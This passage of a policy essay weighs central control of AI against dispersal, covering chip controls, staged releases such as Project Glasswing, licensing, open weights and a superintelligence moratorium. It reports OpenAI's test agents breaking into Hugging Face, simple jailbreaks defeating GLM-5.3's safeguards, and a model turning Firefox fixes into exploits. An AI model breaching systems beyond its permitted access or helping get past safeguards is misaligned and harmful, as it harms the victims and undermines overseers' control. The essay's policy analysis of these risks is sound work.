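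Developers can also get around chip controls through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a memorandum of 23 April 2026 in which the White House accuses foreign developers of doing this without permission. The White House says the copies appear to match the original on selected tests but do not reproduce its full performance. Lebovic replies that this was true until a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and gives the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

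If distillation works that well, chip controls protect a lead only if someone also controls who can query the leading models. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was such a control, though the department issued it for a different reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor call chip controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, but consider them far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. The evidence supports them on misuse, but less clearly on superintelligence. As long as the most advanced training runs need the most chips, a government that knows where the chips are also knows who could attempt such a run. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about a technical breakthrough applies here too. If somebody found a way to train models with far fewer chips, a defence built on chip scarcity could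 fail suddenly, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences.

### What defenders can do with a few months

A restriction can be useful even if it is certain to lapse. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. On this view, a restriction is worth as much as the defensive work people finish before it lapses. AISI similarly calls the lag of open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders.

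The value of a buffer depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software that hospitals use. The software's makers repair 200 a month, and hospitals install each repair two months after its release. If attackers get a comparable model after T months, the number of flaws that hospitals have closed by then is

closed = 200 × (T − 2)

for any T between two and seven months. Before that, hospitals have installed nothing, and after seven months they have closed all 1,000.

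With a buffer of eight months, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, the hospitals would be ready with a month to spare. With 5.5 months, the middle of its range for 2026, 300 flaws would still be open, and with four months, 600 would be. Hospitals could close some of these flaws by installing repairs faster. Cutting their delay from two months to one would close another 200 flaws in the four-month case, as many as an extra month of restriction would, without delaying access to the model any further.

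In this example, the restriction should end once hospitals have fixed the flaws, because further delay would keep a useful tool from everyone else without benefiting them. But the next model will probably find flaws that this one missed, so developers would need a new restriction every few months. These short restrictions might then add up to a permanent one, with the same companies always getting access first.

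Restricting access buys time if the danger begins when a capability spreads, which is often true of misuse. But loss of control can begin with the first developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, where limits on customers' access made no difference. A delay helps prevent loss of control only if the developer uses it to make the system itself safer.

### Project Glasswing and the Firefox repairs

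Anthropic put the idea into practice in April 2026, when it judged its Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for a general release and gave it to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That count does not show how many vulnerabilities the makers repaired, or how many repairs reached users.

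Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got access to the model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla counted 423 security bugs fixed in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. The restricted model may not account for all of the increase, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, according to Anthropic. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025, and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

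The head start was short. AISI observed a similar jump in hacking ability the same month in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. On a set of flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a new attack. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

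Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open-weight models, so its report alone would not be conclusive. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. AISI had little trouble with other open-weight models either, and its testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by asking again a few times.

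Defenders can also lose the benefit of a repair, as happens with Firefox. Mozilla publishes its fixes before it sends them to users, and an attacker can study a fix to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent releases of Firefox. For about $1,000 of computing per release, it produced attacks that could read the files of anyone who opened a malicious web page. In the hospital example, the two months between a repair and its installation would be the most dangerous time if the repair revealed the flaw. A large batch of repairs would give attackers many flaws to choose from.

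Narayanan and Kapoor consider Glasswing important but insufficient. Schools, hospitals and other defenders with little money benefit from a safer Firefox if they install the updates. They get much less help with their own badly configured networks, which browser companies don't check.

The restrictions also left out some capable defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, American frontier models couldn't help because their safeguards didn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions this as evidence that such models have already helped defenders.

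Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. Hugging Face has staff who can use such systems, which most hospitals lack.

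### Later staged releases

OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would first limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers, then widen access through a programme called Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Registration can admit more defenders than a list of chosen partners, but it still favours organisations with staff to apply for access and use the model.

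It is too early to say how much defenders have repaired with Astra. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one should match Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that the earlier lag did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on the Chrome test within about five months, but Irregular's results suggest that Astra is much further ahead.

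Z.ai also staged its release, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Two weeks may be enough to fix an online service that one company runs, but it is not enough for software that hospitals update every two months. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

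Defenders therefore got the least time to prepare from the company with the least control over its model after release. American policy did not lengthen that time. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking ability of some closed models, but it does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web. In August, the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. Such rules could delay American releases and stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, but they could not recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. Criminals would keep their copies, while a company in Hugging Face's position might have to delete the model it used to investigate an attack.

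## Which measures force a choice and which serve both aims

The third premise is that a society cannot have both central control and dispersal. Governments rarely choose between the two in general. They adopt specific laws, treaties and spending plans, many of which hardly change who holds power over AI. Testing the premise therefore requires examining what particular measures would do about each threat.

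### Four groups of resilience measures

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, expertise in government, international cooperation and public education about AI
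- direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI
- spreading power over AI, through competition, open release of models, wide availability of AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one

Except for measures that spread power, Narayanan and Kapoor expect all the measures to be useful no matter what AI becomes, and they call these "no regret" policies. Spreading power through competition and open release would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend that policymakers "cautiously" pursue these measures for now, while getting better at changing course. So they don't hold the third premise in its strictest form, because they think some measures force a choice between the two defences but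 many serve both.

Even the uncontroversial groups of measures are not entirely "no regret". International cooperation could mean anything from sharing test results to a treaty like MIRI's. A hospital becomes safer by using AI to search for flaws in its software, but if it also lets the AI change its systems without approval, a faulty model could shut the hospital down.

### What the two camps agreed in 2025

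*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint statement Asterisk published in November 2025, supports most of this sorting. Six of its eleven points concern policy.

Both camps think that developers have not solved alignment and that tests will often miss misaligned behaviour. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They agree that no current system should have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They want the law to require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to test models during training and at the end of it. They also support stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They think the spread of AI through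 the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it.

Their last point is that very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. Secrecy makes both threats worse. A company that hides its best system might lose control of it before outsiders knew it existed, or the company's chief executive might use it to seize power. However, in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that could see each other's capabilities sometimes took more risks, so disclosure may work better alongside enforced safety rules.

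The statement takes no position on licensing, open-weight release, mergers or a moratorium. The agreement covers what developers should reveal and how people should use AI, but not who may build it. The camps also value the agreed measures differently. The *AI 2027* team thinks these measures mainly gain time, because it doesn't expect controls to hold against strongly superhuman systems.

### Eight measures compared

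The table sets four measures that both camps could accept beside four that would change who may build or hold powerful AI.

| Measure | What it centralises | What it disperses | Effect on loss of control | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Records of failures | Warnings, if others can read the records | Helps developers avoid each other's mistakes | Helps defenders prepare for new attacks |
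| Whistleblower protection | Almost nothing | The power to expose wrongdoing | Helps if staff notice the danger | Helps most against companies and officials |
| Outside audits | Some authority over developers, especially with only one auditor | Knowledge of what models can do | Helps if auditors can detect the danger | Helps, for example by finding hidden loyalties |
| Money and AI tools for defenders | Choice of who gets help | The means of defence | Small benefit, or harm if the tools control critical systems | Helps most against criminals |
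| Developer licensing | The decision on who may build | Nothing | Helps if the regulator refuses the riskiest developers | Mixed: stops some careless releases, but may protect large firms |
| Ban on open-weight release | Access to models and control over their use | Nothing | Mixed: fewer uncontrolled copies, but less outside research | Mixed: delays criminals, but also deprives defenders |
| Single national project | Development, and probably access | Nothing | Uncertain: less racing, but less scrutiny | Increases the danger from those in charge, but may stop minor thieves |
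| Moratorium on superintelligence | The authority to forbid | Nothing new, but nobody can pull ahead | Helps most if it binds every country | Mixed: prevents a monopoly, but creates powers open to abuse |

Incident reporting can provide some of the safety that people hope to get from a merger, while keeping developers separate so that they can still check one another. Suppose five developers run tests with the same hidden fault, and each discovers it only when an AI agent escapes. If each escape has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 41%. If the first developer to discover the fault warns the others and they fix their tests in time, the chance is 10%.

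Attackers can also learn from reports, as they did from Mozilla's published fixes. Developers might therefore send the technical details first to an agency that can warn the people at risk. The agency would hold sensitive information about every developer, but it wouldn't need the power to decide who may build AI.

Licensing is harder to classify because its effects depend on its terms. If a licence costs $10 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but doubles the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting cheaper models would spare small companies this cost. A regulator that must license everyone who meets published safety standards also has less power than one that can favour some applicants over others. But officials may not know how to write such standards for dangers that nobody has seen yet, so they may ask for discretion.

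Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licensing on principle, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Paying for better defences doesn't limit anyone's freedom in this way, so it needs less justification. The AI Futures Project asks in reply whether rules to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would meet this standard.

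The intrusion into Hugging Face has made part of this dispute less important. People who don't believe in superintelligence can still accept that a company should keep its test agents out of other people's computers. Both camps could therefore accept the justification for a licence that required secure test facilities, while a licence that limited how capable a model may be would still depend on a belief in superintelligence.

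### Limits on companies, and what happens as costs fall

The AI Futures Project would not single out open-source AI for a ban, and argues that treaties between states and limits on companies reduce both dangers. It says most attempts to regulate AI for safety have included exceptions meant to protect open-source projects. It expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open-source AI does, and is happy to focus on companies. Its examples of treaties are agreements between the United States and China to slow down together and to restrict rogue states' access to chips.

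The group's argument works well for a joint slowdown, which would hold back the companies and states that are closest to a monopoly. It is less convincing for a pact on chips, because two powers that kept chips from everyone else would hold a larger share of the world's AI capability, even if their reasons were sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor also count export controls and licensing as nonproliferation, so their argument still applies even if nobody wants to single out open-source AI for a ban.

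Enforcement is a more serious problem for the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that as training gets cheaper, monitoring data centres becomes less practical, and restrictions require "increasingly draconian measures" to be effective. If the cost of training fell sixfold each year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $4.6 million three years later. A regulator that began by inspecting a handful of companies would then have to watch every company, university and wealthy individual with that much to spend.

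The exceptions for open-source projects would come under pressure sooner, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months. If the leading companies stopped at a legal limit, their followers might slow down too, with fewer new ideas to copy and no stronger models to distil, but they would probably not stop. The regulator would eventually have to end the exceptions or let open-source developers pass the limit. If it ended them, the AI Futures Project would face the trade-off it hoped to avoid.

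The group could answer that the limits need not last so long. It expects superintelligence soon, so a delay of a few years might be enough if researchers used the time to solve alignment. On Narayanan and Kapoor's slower timeline, a restriction would have to remain effective through many rounds of falling costs. The two camps disagree about enforcement partly because they disagree about how long it would have to last.

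The AI Futures Project also doubts that dispersal helps a government respond to surprises. It asks whether officials could more easily tighten sanctions on foreign terrorists with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The banks are easier to command. But resilience also includes what people can do without waiting for orders, such as restoring a hospital's records from its own backups. And the control over a few banks that lets officials quickly cut off terrorists also lets them cut off their critics.

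### Open-weight release as a policy choice

The AI Futures Project may not want a separate ban on open-weight models, but by the summer of 2026 the American government was considering limits on them. In *open weights*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) describes how Nvidia organised an open letter against such limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, but OpenAI and Google joined days after the letter came out. Anthropic said it did not want a ban, but Masnick argues that the restrictions it did want would take away everything that makes open-weight models good. Both sides have obvious commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to the many firms that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

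The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are currently a greater risk than the models themselves. It values open models partly because they make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information or services. This is a strong argument where the concern is misuse by governments, because a hospital or newspaper that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it after an order like the one that shut down Fable 5. But criminals can also keep using a model that nobody can switch off.

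A ban on open weights would protect less clearly against superintelligence than the dilemma suggests. It would exclude some people who might lose control of advanced AI, but also some who might discover how to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Open weights give outsiders some of that access. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that it may be easier to monitor how people use closed models.

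The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a bargain in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. According to the paper, leading American developers want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

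The bargain combines central and dispersed elements. Frontier developers could coordinate their security, while everyone else would get a steady supply of American models that they could modify and run themselves. The models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so revealing that they threatened the developers' intellectual property. The institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. An antitrust exemption also carries a risk, because companies could use their security discussions to shut out competitors.

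Whether releasing a model's weights is safe depends on what people can already download. Policymakers call the danger a model adds to existing ones its marginal risk. As long as GLM-5.3 is freely available, an American model of the same ability gives criminals little they don't already have. A model with new abilities would add more risk, and its release couldn't be undone, however thoroughly it had been evaluated.

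China may change this comparison. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* describes a draft rule that could restrict transfers of the country's most capable models. The draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and other online services, but they might no longer be able to download and alter the best ones. The public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November 2026.

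Epoch AI estimates that training the leading Chinese open-weight models released up to January 2026 took at most about a seventeenth of the operations in the draft's limit. A leaderboard test could still cover such efficient models if meeting a single threshold were enough. If China stopped publishing its best models, an American release could become the first to give criminals a new capability, which would weaken the case for the Manhattan Institute's schedule.

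In the United States, any limit on publishing weights would also raise a free speech question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the Constitution, but argues that a licensing system should include constitutional speech protections anyway. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints. In practice, a government has to decide before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

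### The moratorium as the hard case

A moratorium on superintelligence falls partly on each side of the dilemma. It requires central authority, but if it works, no company or state can use a superintelligence to dominate the others.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most developed American example. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

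Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

After the pause, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, developers would need the new department's authorisation to build or distribute qualifying models, and its approval to deploy them. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets.

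The bill therefore contains two kinds of central power: a permanent ban, which applies to every developer, and authorisation, which lets officials approve some developers and refuse others. Officials could use authorisation to reward companies that pleased them and punish those that did not, and the treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives reason to worry about that discretion. A ban gives officials fewer favours to grant, though they might still apply its vague definition more strictly to a company they disliked. It prevents a monopoly only if it also binds the government's own laboratories.

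Keep The Future Human, a website that argues against building AGI and superintelligence, says that ruling out both would still leave companies many useful systems to develop. Its examples are narrow tools, passive "oracles" that answer questions, and general systems at human level but no higher. Developers could also combine several components, none close to AGI, into a very capable system that stays under human control. If this is right, a moratorium could leave most of the AI industry dispersed. But a regulator would have to decide when the combined system had become a superintelligence, and the Act defines superintelligence by what a system can do, however many parts it has.

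A limit on training could even narrow the gap between developers. Suppose the leader already has a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, and new training runs must stay below 10²⁵. If better methods cut the operations needed to a third each year, competitors could match the leader's model in about 2.1 years (ln(10)/ln(3)). Further progress would then let every developer go beyond today's frontier without breaking the limit, so the improvements that closed the gap would also undermine the moratorium.

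The Act would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold annually. As methods improve, the department would have to keep lowering the threshold, bringing more developers under its control each time. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about enforcement therefore applies to a moratorium as much as to a ban on open weights. MIRI's draft treaty tries to avoid this by also restricting research, which is more intrusive from the start.

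The pause would also leave ordinary criminals with the open-weight models they already had, while preventing companies from releasing stronger models to help hospitals defend themselves. The Standard reports that nobody could modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause. Read literally, this might prevent a developer from retraining a model to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. An exception for safety repairs would solve this, but officials would have to decide which changes qualified.

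The Act is unlikely to become law soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. But Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce their bill in the new Congress, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

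### Stability between rival states

An American moratorium would also need other countries to cooperate, and the Act calls for international agreements. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) consider what such cooperation could aim for in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own future, and a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough for people to build that ecosystem.

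Predd and colleagues call these conditions interdependent, a useful correction to the third premise, since the dilemma presents security against superintelligence and a dispersed, resilient society as competing aims. Agreements between states could make domestic resilience easier, because governments that fear falling behind may have little patience for audits or for slow improvements in hospital security. Resilience could also reduce conflict between states, because a country confident in its defences has less reason to attack a rival's AI project.

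*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026), a summary for Chinese readers from Fudan University, emphasises the paper's concern with "agency and optionality", or people's ability to direct their own future and keep choices open. Yuan is most struck by the paper's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid losing their capacity for self-determination. A superintelligence beyond human control could take that capacity from both countries, and a rival with a monopoly on advanced AI could take it from one. Both governments therefore have a reason to prevent either outcome, even if neither trusts the other.

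In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to avoid choosing between racing and restriction. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to prevent disaster whatever course AI takes and to preserve as many options as possible for later leaders. Much of this belongs with Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies, but the military part may not, because a rival may not be able to tell whether the preparations are for defence or attack.

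### How much of AI policy the conflict covers

The AI Futures Project thinks of Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The table also suggests more overlap than conflict. Only the ban on open-weight release and the single national project would clearly give a few actors control over AI capability. Licensing and a moratorium might do so, depending on how lawmakers design them. Incident reports, whistleblower protection, audits and help for defenders can serve both aims, and governments can adopt them without first agreeing on what AI will become.

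But counting measures understates the conflict, because the uncontroversial ones mostly provide information or limit damage. An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, and an employee can tell the newspapers, but if the developer carries on anyway, somebody needs the authority to stop it. Courts and existing regulators may be enough for ordinary AI, where a late decision may be tolerable, but for a superintelligence the decision might have to come before training ends and apply to every developer in the world.

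The third premise is therefore false for most of AI policy. It is closest to true for decisions about who may train and hold the most capable systems. If superintelligence is decades away, governments can make years of progress on measures that both camps support before those decisions become urgent. If it is only a few years away, governments that adopt those measures will still have to make the most important decision.

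## Choosing a policy without knowing which threat is greater

The fourth premise is that policymakers cannot know which threat is greater. This uncertainty matters most when they decide who may train and hold the most capable systems, since measures that serve both aims are worth adopting either way. Governments often make hard choices by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do, then choosing the policy with the lowest expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor think this method fails for AI catastrophes because nobody can justify the probabilities.

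### The case against probabilities

The newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) argues that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: with past events of the same kind, with a reliable model, or with the forecaster's own judgement.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether developers can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that the number of deaths AI has caused so far would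 probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but only from today's systems, which are not the ones people fear.

Astronomers can model asteroid risk well because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use physics to calculate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far more tenuous than those about asteroids, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

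That leaves judgement, and a forecaster's good track record doesn't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a figure below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%.

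Such errors are sometimes easier to detect than the example suggests. If the same two people forecast a thousand separate one-in-a-million events, the cautious one would expect about ten to happen, and the mistake would be clear when none did. But nobody has a thousand comparable AI catastrophes to test forecasters on, so the main obstacle is still the lack of a reference class.

Calculating expected loss also requires assigning a value to each outcome, and people disagree about values. Someone who counts everybody who might ever be born could regard extinction as so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite penalty makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence is. Other people put great weight on freedom from restrictions they could reasonably reject, and nobody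 knows how to put a number on that freedom.

A reader of the essay argues that AI risk has no obvious "no action" case to measure policies against. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid before anyone acts, because its path doesn't depend on policy. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A government therefore can't tell from a single probability of doom how much a particular law would reduce the risk.

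In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose two tests for AI policy. They say policymakers should prefer measures that people with a wide range of values can accept, and that still help, or at least do no harm, if the key assumptions behind them are wrong. A programme to repair hospital software passes both tests. Deciding who may train the most capable systems is harder, because central control fails the second test if AI is a normal technology, and wide release may fail it if superintelligence is near.

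### Early 2020 and the idea of a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against people's intentions with disastrous results, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, they say, when an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war at 10% over a decade, more observation is unlikely to reveal how events will unfold.

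The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction is incoherent. Someone who knew the future would put the probability of each, nuclear war and AI catastrophe, at either 0% or 100%, and human forecasters disagree about both. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but only by degree. It also calls Narayanan and Kapoor inconsistent, because they worry that AI will erode social trust though they have no precise model of that either.

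Even if the distinction were sound, the AI Futures Project thinks it would be dangerous to neglect speculative risks. It compares the AI debate with early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the outbreak in Wuhan to a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought the world rarely changes that quickly. The pandemic forecast still depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well outside China, but by the time anyone had proof, it might have been too late to act. The group concedes that other scares, such as the one about Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It asks only that people use their best judgement and don't treat a very uncertain danger as if they were certain it was safe.

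The comparison with Covid-19 supports early preparation better than it supports central control. In early March 2020, a government could have bought masks and tests and lost little if the virus had faded away. Closing every school required more confidence that the threat was serious. Rising case numbers settled the argument about the virus within weeks, but the two AI camps found no strong disagreement about the near term, so events in that period may not settle theirs.

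Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. He points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their belief that restrictions would increase it.

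Their 2024 essay puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This rule is sensible for most laws, but it makes wide availability the default, and a government cannot withdraw a published model if that default turns out to be wrong.

Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, defends forecasting in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can see who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of test results or economic effects can be useful, but they disagree with her about whether skill at predicting such milestones is evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

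### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) about AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its late 2022 tournament the best exercise of its kind. In 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Its latest figures come from a survey that ended in June and appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

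| Survey | Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction from AI | 3% (middle half: 0.25% to 12%) |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | 0.38% (middle half: almost 0 to 1%) |
| 2023 | Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% |
| 2023 | Concerned group | Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% |
| 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

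The table shows how little agreement there is, but it doesn't show a trend, because the surveys asked about different outcomes. The two 2023 groups' estimates differed by a factor of about 170, though the institute had chosen the groups because they disagreed. In the 2022 tournament, few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The wording of survey questions can also matter. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to answer a large survey of AI researchers because he thought its questions were written from the perspective of "AI-doomers". Half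 of the survey's respondents put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Experts are just as unsure how important AI will be. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to electricity's, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make, and a 35% chance that it will be larger, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans.

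Finding the right expert would not settle which threat is greater. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Expectations can also differ between the panel and people closer to policy. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and over half thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they could accept.

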